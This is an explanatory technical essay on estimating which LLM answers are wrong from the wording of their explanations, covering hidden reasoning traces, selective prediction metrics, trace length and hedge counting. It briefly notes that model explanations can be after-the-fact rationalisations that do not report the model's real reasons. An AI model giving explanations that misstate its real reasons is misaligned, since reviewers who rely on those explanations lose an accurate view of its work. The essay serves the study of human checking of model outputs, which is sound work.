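# Flagging likely AI errors from the text of the model's own explanation

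## What it means to flag errors from an explanation, and how flags are scored

Large language models often give reasons along with their answers. Some of the answers are wrong, and when a model produces thousands of them a day, nobody can check them all. The wording of the reasons is an easily obtained hint about which ones to check. Error detection from explanations tries to find a rule that uses this wording to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that people can spend their time checking the answers with high estimates.

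In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models read transcripts of mathematics lessons, label what the teacher was doing in each utterance, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning, and concisely explain each label. Trained mathematics educators had already labelled the same transcripts, so the researchers could mark every model label right or wrong. In one explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, described a teacher rewording a student's question about a floating object to make clear that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". In another, it described a teacher who "explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning ('why') for their answer". The first label was wrong and the second was right. Ahtisham and colleagues acknowledge that a reader would not find this obvious. They identify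 "might not be" as a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, and "explicitly asks" as a plain description of something observable.

Each output comes with a justification, meaning any text in which the model gives reasons for its answer. An error detector combines one or more text signals from the justification, such as its length, its hedges, or the evidence it cites, into a risk score. Outputs that score below a cut-off are accepted, and the rest go to a person or another system for checking. Ahtisham and colleagues propose this kind of pipeline for classroom research, with flagged labels going to a human reviewer or to a second, more specialised analysis.

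Hedges can be more common in the explanations of wrong answers and still be little help in choosing which answers to check. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that 12% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones have a hedge in their explanations. With a large enough sample, we could be almost certain that this difference is real. Yet only 11.8% of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, so a reviewer who checked the hedged answers would find errors barely more often than one who picked answers at random. Whether a detector based on such a correlation improves anyone's decisions depends on how strong the correlation is, how common errors are, and how much time or money checking takes.

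### The texts a detector can read

The two classroom sentences are rationales, which are short explanations written for the reader alongside or after the answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer, and it can run to thousands of words. Many providers now hide the trace and supply a summary instead. The answer itself can also serve as the explanation, particularly when it is an essay or a diagnosis that includes reasons for its claims.

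These texts relate to the answer in different ways. The model uses the trace when it computes its final answer, so a long trace may reflect a lot of work. A rationale written after a label cannot affect that label, and its length reflects only how much the model wrote to justify it. A summary's length and hedges depend partly on the system that wrote the summary. A finding about one kind of text should therefore be tested again before anyone relies on it for another.

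What a user can read also depends on what the provider releases, and in late 2026 the leading providers release little. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, leave the summary field empty by default. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text and sends a summary only to developers who opt in. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that some requests for a summary return none, so a detector built on summaries needs a rule for missing text. Google also provides summaries instead of the raw text. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes these "thought summaries" as abbreviated output, and Google's guide to its Gemini interface calls them summarised versions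 of the model's raw thoughts.

The providers disclose how much hidden text there was. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with each response, Google Cloud's interface returns a similar count, and Anthropic bills for the full trace even when it shows none of it. A user can therefore estimate the length of a hidden trace but cannot count the hedges in it.

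Users can still get a rationale from any of these models by asking for one. However, Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the visible response, so it is safer to ask what in the input supports the answer than to ask about the model's thinking. Models also sometimes omit the rationale. In the classroom study, they gave no explanation for about 500 of roughly 30,800 labels, and the researchers excluded those labels. A working pipeline can't exclude them, so its designers must decide whether to accept or check a label that has no explanation.

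The main alternative to flagging errors from the explanation's text is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens. At each step, a language model assigns every token i in its vocabulary a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability. If a model labels an utterance "restating" after giving that word a probability of 0.55 and "revoicing" 0.40, the label looks less reliable than one with a probability of 0.99.

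Access to log-probabilities has narrowed. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers to drop any request for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept that setting, but the cheaper GPT-6 Luna does. Even when log-probabilities are available, access can be incomplete. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off got the log-probability of the chosen token, but ran into server errors when they requested two or more of the leading candidates at each step.

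In the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt asked whether the absence of log-probabilities from Google's models was a fault. J_Kvt was told that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that same day, when they began to produce an error message.

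Logits have a further problem that better access would not fix. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, point out that a reasoning trace largely determines the logits of the answer that follows it. Once a trace has concluded "so the answer is B", the token "B" is close to certain, however doubtful the reasoning was, and recovering that doubt would take several samples. The access restrictions don't apply to people who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, since they can read the whole trace and every logit. For everyone else, the rationale is often the only justification available word for word, which partly explains the interest in it.

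### Why an explanation need not be true to be useful

One objection is that the explanation may not give the model's real reasons. An explanation is faithful when it reports the considerations that produced the answer, and many researchers have warned that model explanations can be rationalisations after the fact. Ahtisham and colleagues accept this warning. They treat their rationales as text whose form may still carry diagnostic information, without assuming that the rationales reflect the model's inner workings.

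Flagging errors from explanations can work because prediction requires only correlation. Suppose some classroom utterances are hard to classify. These utterances lead to more wrong labels and to vaguer explanations, since the transcript contains less that plainly fits any label. Wrong labels and vague explanations will then turn up together, even if no explanation mentions the difficulty, and even though rewriting a vague explanation in firmer words would not correct the label.

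Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is wrong when its explanation has some feature. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the feature appears with wrong answers divided by how often it appears with right ones. If the ratio is 3, seeing the feature triples the odds of error, regardless of why the feature appears.

In the floating object example, "might not be" qualifies a point about volume that the teacher was clarifying for the student. It has no bearing on whether the label fits the teacher's remark, though the researchers read it as a sign of the model's uncertainty. A program that counts hedges will count it regardless. If explanations of wrong labels discuss the content of the lesson more often, the count will still predict error, but for a reason that has little to do with the model's doubt.

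In a more systematic example, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions and recorded each yes or no. They then fitted a simple statistical classifier to surface features of the reasoning each model wrote before its yes or no. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success at least as well as the model's own yes or no. The models were reasoning about their ability to answer, not justifying an answer, but the result is still a clear example of wording that contains information about correctness missing from the model's stated conclusion.

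A faithful explanation does not guarantee that errors can be predicted from it either. If a model bases its answer on a wrong date and gives that date as its reason, the explanation is faithful, but it is worded just as it would be for a correct date, so a detector that reads only the wording cannot distinguish the two cases.

A detector that does not rely on faithful explanations is less certain to keep working than one that does. If explanations gave the model's true reasons for an answer, weak reasons would show whatever the style. A correlation based on habits of phrasing lasts only until those habits change, which can happen with a new prompt, subject or model. Ahtisham and colleagues say that prompt wording and limits on explanation length, among other things, could alter the signal they found.

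### From a score to a decision

Letting a classifier decline to answer is usually called the reject option. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), a paper on image models, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Chow's rule compares the penalties for accepting and rejecting an answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an accepted error and c for a rejection, where c is between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an average penalty of 1 − p, while rejecting it always has a penalty of c. The rule is therefore to accept when p is at least 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for having to check an answer is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the rule accepts answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the rule as creating an explicit trade-off between the share of predictions accepted and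 the error among them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener gave this trade-off its modern form in 2010, under the name selective prediction. A selective model pairs a function f, which makes predictions, with a function g, which outputs 1 to accept a case or 0 to reject it. Coverage is the share of cases that g accepts. Selective risk is the average loss among the accepted cases, which is their error rate when answers are simply right or wrong. As the cut-off becomes more lenient, coverage rises and selective risk usually does too. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which builds the reject option into a neural network, credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the curve that plots risk against coverage. A useless score gives a flat curve because the accepted cases have the same error rate as the full set.

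El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied an extreme variant, perfect selective classification, which *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes as letting the algorithm predict only where it is certain to be right. The best strategy is to keep every candidate classifier that fits the data so far and predict only where all of them agree. The wording of an explanation cannot support that kind of certainty. Work on neural networks has aimed for a tolerable error rate instead. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained classifier, a labelled sample and a target selective risk, and construct a g that meets the target with high probability while accepting as much as possible.

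*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares three standard definitions of a good cut-off. Chow's definition sets one penalty for errors and another for rejections. The second caps selective risk and maximises coverage, and the third fixes a minimum coverage and minimises risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the last two as the main working versions of the problem. In practice, the choice tends to depend on what is scarce. A team with two reviewers and a forty-hour week has a coverage constraint, while a publisher that has promised an error rate below 1% has a risk constraint.

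Flagging errors from explanations differs from most selective prediction in two ways. First, the score comes from the words of the justification rather than from the input or the classifier's own outputs. Second, a rejected case usually goes to a reviewer, who may correct the error, miss it, or change a right answer to a wrong one. The overall error rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as on selective risk, which covers only the accepted cases.

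### One detector, two workloads

Suppose 10% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector catches 60% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct outputs. It flags 600 of the 1,000 errors and 1,800 of the 9,000 correct outputs, so reviewers receive 2,400 cases, a quarter of them wrong. The other 7,600 outputs are accepted with 400 errors among them, an error rate of about 5.3%. If the reviewers fix every error they receive, 4% of the 10,000 outputs remain wrong. Picking 2,400 outputs at random would have caught about 240 errors and left the error rate among the accepted outputs at about 10%.

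If the same detector is used on a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time, it catches 120 of 200 errors but also flags 1,960 of 9,800 correct outputs, so only about 6% of its flags are right.

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 2% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged, of 10,000 | 2,400 | 2,080 |
| Errors among them | 600 | 120 |
| Precision | 25% | 5.8% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
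| Matthews correlation | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 76% | 79% |
| Selective risk | 5.3% | 1.0% |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. Precision is lower in the second column because errors are rarer there. In both columns, the detector flags 60% of errors and 20% of correct answers, so its likelihood ratio is 3, meaning that a flag triples the odds of an error. Tripling odds of 1 to 9 gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Tripling odds of 2 to 98 gives 6 to 98, a probability of 5.8%.

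AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because it compares errors with correct outputs one pair at a time, it does not depend on how many of each there are. This makes it a good measure for comparing detectors across datasets, but a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer will have to handle.

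F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. Both depend on which class counts as the target. On the first workload, the detector's F1 is 0.35 when errors are the target and 0.87 when correct outputs are. A detector that accepts everything, and so catches no errors, would score 0.95 by the second measure. Published figures do not always make clear which class is the target. Ahtisham and colleagues describe their recall in one place as evidence that they identify most of the incorrect labels, and in another as protection against discarding valid ones. Accuracy, the share of all outputs sorted correctly, has a similar weakness, since the example detector scores 78% and one that never flags anything scores 90%.

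Matthews correlation avoids the problem. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, "flagged" and "wrong". It equals the number of errors caught times the number of correct outputs accepted, minus the number of false alarms times the number of missed errors, all divided by the square root of the product of four totals (flagged, accepted, wrong and right). The result runs from −1 to 1 and stays the same if the two classes swap roles. Flagging everything or nothing earns no credit. But the correlation falls as errors become rare, from 0.28 to 0.14 here.

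These measures aren't enough to decide whether to use the detector, because they don't include the harm an error does or the effort a review takes. In the first workload, reviewers who recognise every error they see would read four flagged outputs, or 19 accepted ones, for each error they find. Checking nothing is best if missing an error is less bad than doing four reviews, and checking everything is best if it is worse than doing 19. The detector changes the best policy only between those two points. In the second workload the range is about 17 to 99 reviews, so the same detector, with the same AUROC, is useful to a different set of people.

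The last property to measure is calibration. Moran and Whiting distinguish two senses of the term, one in which scores merely rank outcomes correctly and one in which stated probabilities match observed frequencies. AUROC already covers ranking, so calibration here has the second sense: a quarter of all outputs with a risk score of 25% should turn out wrong. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking or the AUROC. A team that always checks the riskiest 500 outputs would still check the same ones, but a team that applies Chow's rule needs calibrated scores because the rule compares a probability with a cost.

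Changing the workload also breaks calibration. Suppose the detector's designers fitted it on a workload where 10% of outputs were wrong, so that a flag meant a 25% chance of error, and that preventing one error is worth ten reviews. Checking every flag is then worthwhile. If the team moves the detector to the 2% workload without refitting it, it will still report a 25% chance of error for each flag, when the true figure is 5.8%. The team will carry out 2,080 reviews to prevent 120 errors, which are worth only 1,200 reviews.

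## Length as the first signal

Measuring the length of a justification requires no word list or trained classifier, and length is the one property of a hidden reasoning trace that providers still disclose. Length is therefore the baseline for every other text signal, because a more elaborate measure is worth using only if it finds errors that a token count misses. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. Their wrong answers usually follow longer traces than their right ones.

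### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Hard questions take more steps to answer and offer more chances to go wrong, so longer answers are more often wrong. But wrong answers also tend to be longer than right answers to the same question. *ShorterBetter* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, describes a test in which two small reasoning models each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other.

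Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, adjusted for difficulty statistically. They gave 13 models pairs of statements that seem to conflict, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", and asked for an explanation that lets both be true. (She might buy it for her colleagues.) They then fitted a regression of this form:

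log-odds of success = model term + β × log₂(length) + γ × difficulty

Difficulty here is the share of 100 human annotators who called the pair a contradiction. The fitted β corresponds to 44.3% lower odds of success for each doubling of output length. An explanation with a 50% chance of success at 1,000 tokens would have about a 36% chance at 2,000. The annotators' judgments only roughly indicate how hard a pair is for a model, so difficulty may still explain part of this effect.

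Backtracking also lengthens traces, because a model that abandons one approach and tries another writes more than a model whose first approach works. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) counted "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many continuations. In two reasoning models, the median correlation between this count and trace length was well above 0.8.

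Sometimes a model repeats itself instead of making progress. Devic and colleagues had to change one model's sampling settings because it kept getting stuck in loops. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces more systematically, adjusting for length. Wrong traces repeated more five-word sequences on one set of tasks, but there was no clear difference on H-ARC, a set of grid puzzles.

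The last common reason wrong responses are longer is truncation. A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and it is also as long as the limit allows. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) allowed models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Reasoning models reached that limit on 8% to 11% of their attempts at AIME, an American mathematics competition, but on fewer than 1% at the easier MATH-500 benchmark. The software that runs the model records why each response ended, so finding these cases doesn't require a classifier. A pipeline should send them for checking before it measures anything else, or they will make length look more useful than it is for finished answers. Truncation doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) excluded truncated responses, and the median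 wrong trace was still 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

Devic and colleagues also tested whether the pattern is a by-product of training. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong response by the response's length, so longer wrong responses are penalized less. The researchers trained a small model with GRPO and, separately, with a variant that omits this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the signal does not depend on the division.

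None of these explanations makes length itself a cause of error. Braun and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, answer 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?", without reasoning. They then inserted reasoning traces that only counted upwards, for up to 20,000 tokens. The original answer was still the model's top choice at every length they tested. A detector based on length would nonetheless rate "white" as far riskier after 20,000 tokens of counting than after none.

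Extra reasoning can cause errors. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced reasoning models to continue past their natural stopping point and found that accuracy fell. The likely cause is what the models write in the additional steps, which may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Cutting ordinary long traces short would not necessarily prevent errors, because the questions that led to them would be just as hard.

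### How well length predicts errors

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, all built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. They used three prompts and averaged the results over the datasets. The average AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 for the reasoning models and from 0.56 to 0.63 for two Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training. They concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi cites their ranges as 0.62–0.79 and 0.56–0.60, but in Devic and colleagues' tables an average of 0.79 appears only when they combine length with the model's stated confidence.

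The scores behind these averages varied widely between datasets. For the four larger reasoning models, length reached 0.85 on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, but only 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions that the models got wrong more often than right. Length was generally weaker on datasets where accuracy was lower, so it may be least useful for the models that most need checking.

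Devic and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which is low for reasoning models, so truncation could have inflated their results. A second set of runs, with a cap of 8,192 tokens and more random sampling, suggests that it did not inflate them much. The average for one model was 0.728, compared with 0.735 under the lower cap, and the average for another was 0.693, compared with 0.720.

Althoubi's study challenges the conclusion about training. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 responses. Four of the eight were two Qwen3 models, each counted once with reasoning mode on and once with it off, which allows a comparison with the weights held fixed. A response counted as correct only if its final number or option letter exactly matched the answer key.

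On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. It was no more informative for the four reasoning models, which had a mean of 0.872, than for the other four, which had a mean of 0.878. Gemma-3-27B, which had received no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative for reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

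Althoubi reconciles the two studies by pointing to answer format. Length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks and 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. Althoubi argues that length varies widely with difficulty in open-ended mathematics but barely varies on the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used.

Multiple choice also limits what any signal can achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model can solve a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Lucky and unlucky guesses look the same, so no signal from the model's output can separate them, and the highest possible AUROC is K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options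 each. That gives K = 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.735. On open-ended mathematics, guesses are almost never right, so the ceiling is close to 1.

Format is plausibly part of the explanation, but the data do not separate it from subject, because all of Althoubi's open-ended questions are competition mathematics. The earlier study includes two free-response datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and their results are not consistently different from those on the other datasets. For the larger reasoning models, length scored 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.66 to 0.75 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. Format also cannot explain why length worked better on the same questions after reasoning training.

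Length may be informative when a model writes out its working and the questions differ in how much working they need, which would be consistent with both studies. Models without reasoning training write out their working for competition mathematics, where Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500. They have less working to write out for trivia. On TriviaQA, a Qwen2.5 model without reasoning training averaged 755 characters for right answers and 886 for wrong ones, while a reasoning model built on the same family averaged 2,666 and 4,601.

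A length rule also transfers poorly between benchmarks. In all eight of Althoubi's models, the AUROC of length was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. About three-quarters of the problems in those four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the change in format may explain much of the drop. A fixed cut-off would transfer even worse. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A cut-off of 8,000 tokens might suit MATH-500, but it would flag a typical response on AIME, where the model was right 72% of the time.

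Longer explanations can also be more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most of the tested models did slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 in the longest. The correlations were below 0.2 and were statistically significant for only two models. Perhaps a longer search through a document finds more of the relationships in it. A team should therefore check whether longer answers are more or less accurate on its own task before flagging them.

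### Graders that are biased by length

All these figures rely on a grader to decide which answers are wrong. If the grader's mistakes depend on length, a length-based detector gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes as well as the model's.

Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length then does not help identify errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader compares each answer's wording with a short reference answer and wrongly fails a quarter of the long right answers. It marks 300 answers as wrong, 200 of them long, and 700 as right, 300 of them long. Measured against these marks, length has an AUROC of 0.62, which is as high as some of the genuine results above. A grader that favoured long answers would lower the AUROC and could hide a real signal.

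According to Althoubi, Santilli and colleagues (2025) found this distortion in practice. Token count looked competitive with other confidence measures under ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which score an answer's similarity to a reference text, but it ranked last under a grader that was insensitive to length. Many other measures also depend on length, so they can benefit in the same way. For example, the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token.

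Exact-match grading removes most, but not all, of the problem. Gemma-3-12B gave no recognisable option in about 7% of its GPQA-Diamond responses, usually because it returned a computed value instead of a letter. Althoubi's grader counted these responses as wrong, and they tended to be longer, which inflates the multiple-choice results for the Gemma models.

Devic et al. and Chan et al. both used a language model as the grader, which leaves more room for bias. In the contradiction study, two of the researchers checked 104 explanations by hand. They agreed with each other on 79, and the grader matched their verdict on 82.3% of those. However, overall agreement doesn't show whether the grader makes mistakes equally often on long and short answers, which is what matters here. A team can check this by grading a sample of each by hand and comparing the grader's error rates.

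### Removing length from other signals

Many text signals increase with length. A trace of 4,000 tokens will usually contain more hedges, quotations and question marks than a trace of 500. If wrong answers have longer traces, all of these counts will predict error, even when they provide no information about it beyond what the token count provides.

Length comparisons should stay within one task and one model. In the contradiction study, successful explanations averaged 118 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded 63% of the time, and about 6,200 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which succeeded 16% of the time. If explanations from different models were pooled, length would mostly indicate which model wrote each one, which the user already knows.

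A simple way to remove the effect of length is to compare only answers of similar length. Braun and colleagues sorted the outputs for each model and benchmark into ten bins by token count, computed the AUROC within each bin and averaged the results. The AUROC of length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, which was expected because lengths barely differ within a bin, and which shows that the matching worked. TokUR, which runs the model over each answer five times, mostly with small random changes to its weights, dropped from 0.696 to 0.602. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, dropped only from 0.673 to 0.658. TokUR scored slightly higher than average entropy before matching, but more of its performance came from length.

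Bins need a lot of data. With a smaller sample, a team can use residualizing, which means removing the part of a feature that length already predicts. For outputs from one model on one task, this takes a single regression:

feature = a + b × log₂(length) + residual

The residual is how much higher or lower the feature is than usual for an answer of that length. On a log scale, each doubling of length is an equal step, so a few very long traces don't dominate the fit. Taking the logarithm does not change the AUROC of length itself.

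Suppose the feature is the number of times "however" appears, and a team has six graded outputs. The best-fitting line predicts two uses at 500 tokens and two more each time the length doubles.

| Output | Tokens | Uses of "however" | Predicted from length | Residual | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| B | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | +1 | Wrong |
| C | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | −1 | Right |
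| D | 2,000 | 7 | 6 | +1 | Right |
| E | 2,000 | 5 | 6 | −1 | Wrong |
| F | 4,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Wrong |

In seven of the nine possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer uses "however" more times, so the raw count has an AUROC of 0.78, the same as length. The residuals are +1, −1 and 0 for both the wrong and the right answers, so the residual has an AUROC of 0.5. In this sample, the count of "however" therefore adds no information beyond length.

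Dividing the count of "however" by length can overcorrect. The count grows more slowly than the text, so long answers have low densities. Output A has four uses per 1,000 tokens, and output F has two. The AUROC of density is 0.33, which might lead a team to conclude that "however" is a sign of a right answer, when density is only falling as length rises.

A straight line may also fit badly, even with log length. Althoubi replaced the values with their ranks before residualizing, which works for any relationship that only rises or only falls. After this step, a hedge count that had looked like a strong signal for one model fell below chance. Researchers who have several answers to each question can also remove the effect of question difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* uses a regression that predicts each text feature from correctness, log length, the model and the individual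 question. A working detector cannot include a term for the individual question, because a new question has no graded answers.

Residualizing measures what a feature adds, but the finished detector should normally keep length as well:

log-odds of error = β₀ + β₁ × log₂(length) + β₂ × residual

Replacing the residual with the raw feature changes β₀ and β₁ but leaves β₂ and every predicted risk the same, provided the fit has no penalty on large coefficients. If β₂ is close to zero on new data, the team can drop the feature and use the token count alone.

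## Hedging and other words of doubt

When a model's justification is available, hedges are an obvious signal to try after length, because people use words such as "might" and "probably" for claims they are unsure of. Models hedge more when they are wrong, but they also hedge when they are right, and many of their wrong answers contain no hedge. Long traces also contain more hedges because they are long.

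### How to count hedges

Most researchers start from a word list. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) searches reasoning traces for 42 words and phrases, including "might", "could", "perhaps", "usually" and "it seems that". *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searches for "wait", "hmm", "actually", "hold on", "not sure" and a few others. Both papers call what they measure hedging, but their lists have no entry in common. "Might" is a hedge in the ordinary sense, while "wait" usually signals that the model is about to reconsider something. A trace can contain many words from one list and none from the other, so a result from one list may not hold for another.

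The measured rate of hedging also depends on the unit. An example is the text "The angle could be 60 degrees. Perhaps it might possibly be 45. The answer is 45." Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measure the share of sentences with at least one hedge, which here is two out of three, or 67%. Lee and colleagues divide the number of markers by the amount of text, which here is four hedges in 16 words, or 25 per 100 words. The sentence with three hedges counts once in the sentence rate and three times in the word rate. The sentence rate also requires software to find where sentences end, which is difficult in a trace full of equations and fragments.

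A word list doesn't account for how a word is used. Every sentence below contains a word from Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' list, but only two express doubt about an answer.

| Sentence | Listed word | What it does | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer might be 12. | might | Weakens a claim | Yes |
| The answer is probably not 12. | probably | Weakens a denial | Yes |
| The answer could not possibly be 12. | could, possibly | Strengthens a denial | No |
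| The six outcomes are equally likely. | likely | States a probability | No |
| The digit 7 appears twice. | appears | Describes a fact | No |
| The student wrote, "It may float." | may | Reports someone else's doubt | No |
| You may want to ask a pharmacist. | may | Makes advice polite | No |

A rule for negation has to list specific combinations rather than cancel every hedge near "not", because "could not possibly" is a confident denial, while "might not" and "probably not" still express doubt. Quotations are easier to handle, since a program can delete anything in quotation marks before it counts hedges. It should also delete phrases copied from the input. Models often restate the question, and a medical question that asks for the "most likely diagnosis" adds a hedge to every trace that repeats it. Neither deletion catches a paraphrase, such as the classroom explanation in which "might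 not be" was part of the teacher's point about volume.

People don't always agree on what counts as a hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two raters sort model replies into three levels of verbal uncertainty. The raters' agreement was only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the replies again and reached 1.0. The paper's rubric groups "likely" with plain statements, whereas Vanhoyweghen and colleagues count it as a hedge.

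A language model can also find the hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, extract the uncertainty markers from each sentence. On 300 samples that they annotated themselves, the model missed no markers, and 97% of those it extracted were correct. A team that prefers a word list can also test it on a hand-marked sample.

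### Politeness, genre and habit

Even a correctly identified hedge may have little to do with whether the answer is right. For example, "Side effects may include nausea" is accurate for a drug that nauseates some patients. Academic writers hedge by convention, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues drew their word list partly from studies of academic writing. A model that has learned these genres will use their hedges in both right and wrong answers.

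Hedging rates are hard to compare across subjects. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' traces, the median share of hedged sentences was about 10% on a mathematics benchmark and about 20% on a much harder one that covers many subjects. They attribute the increase to difficulty. But the harder benchmark also includes biology, chemistry and the humanities, where hedged prose is more common than in mathematics, so genre may explain some of the increase.

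Reasoning models often write "wait" out of habit, and the word can introduce a check of an answer that is already right. Lee and colleagues describe two competition problems on which a model reached the right answer, wrote "wait", and then rechecked its work until it ran out of tokens. On one of these problems, a version of the model with further training wrote "Wait, let me double-check the logic", confirmed its result and answered correctly.

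Liu and Cohan tested whether models use each hedge consistently. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use no more than one uncertainty marker per sentence when unsure. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. Averaging these shares over every sentence that contains "perhaps", for example, gives the confidence level that "perhaps" stands for in that model and dataset.

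These averages were fairly stable within a dataset. When the researchers used them to predict confidence in new sentences with the same marker, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the same marker also tended to go with lower confidence on datasets where the model was less accurate.

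The order of the markers, from least to most confident, looked more stable largely because the researchers had included "no hedge" as a marker. When they removed it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A detector that gives "possibly" more weight than "perhaps" is therefore likely to lose much of the benefit of doing so on a new task, while the difference between hedging and not hedging should carry over better. Liu and Cohan also suggest that models may use some of their more confident markers automatically, regardless of their uncertainty.

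### Hedges in short answers

Short answers contain few hedges, so the useful measure is whether an answer contains any. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. For example, the incomplete version of a question about which tribe Geronimo led was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, which left 1,169 attempted answers across both versions.

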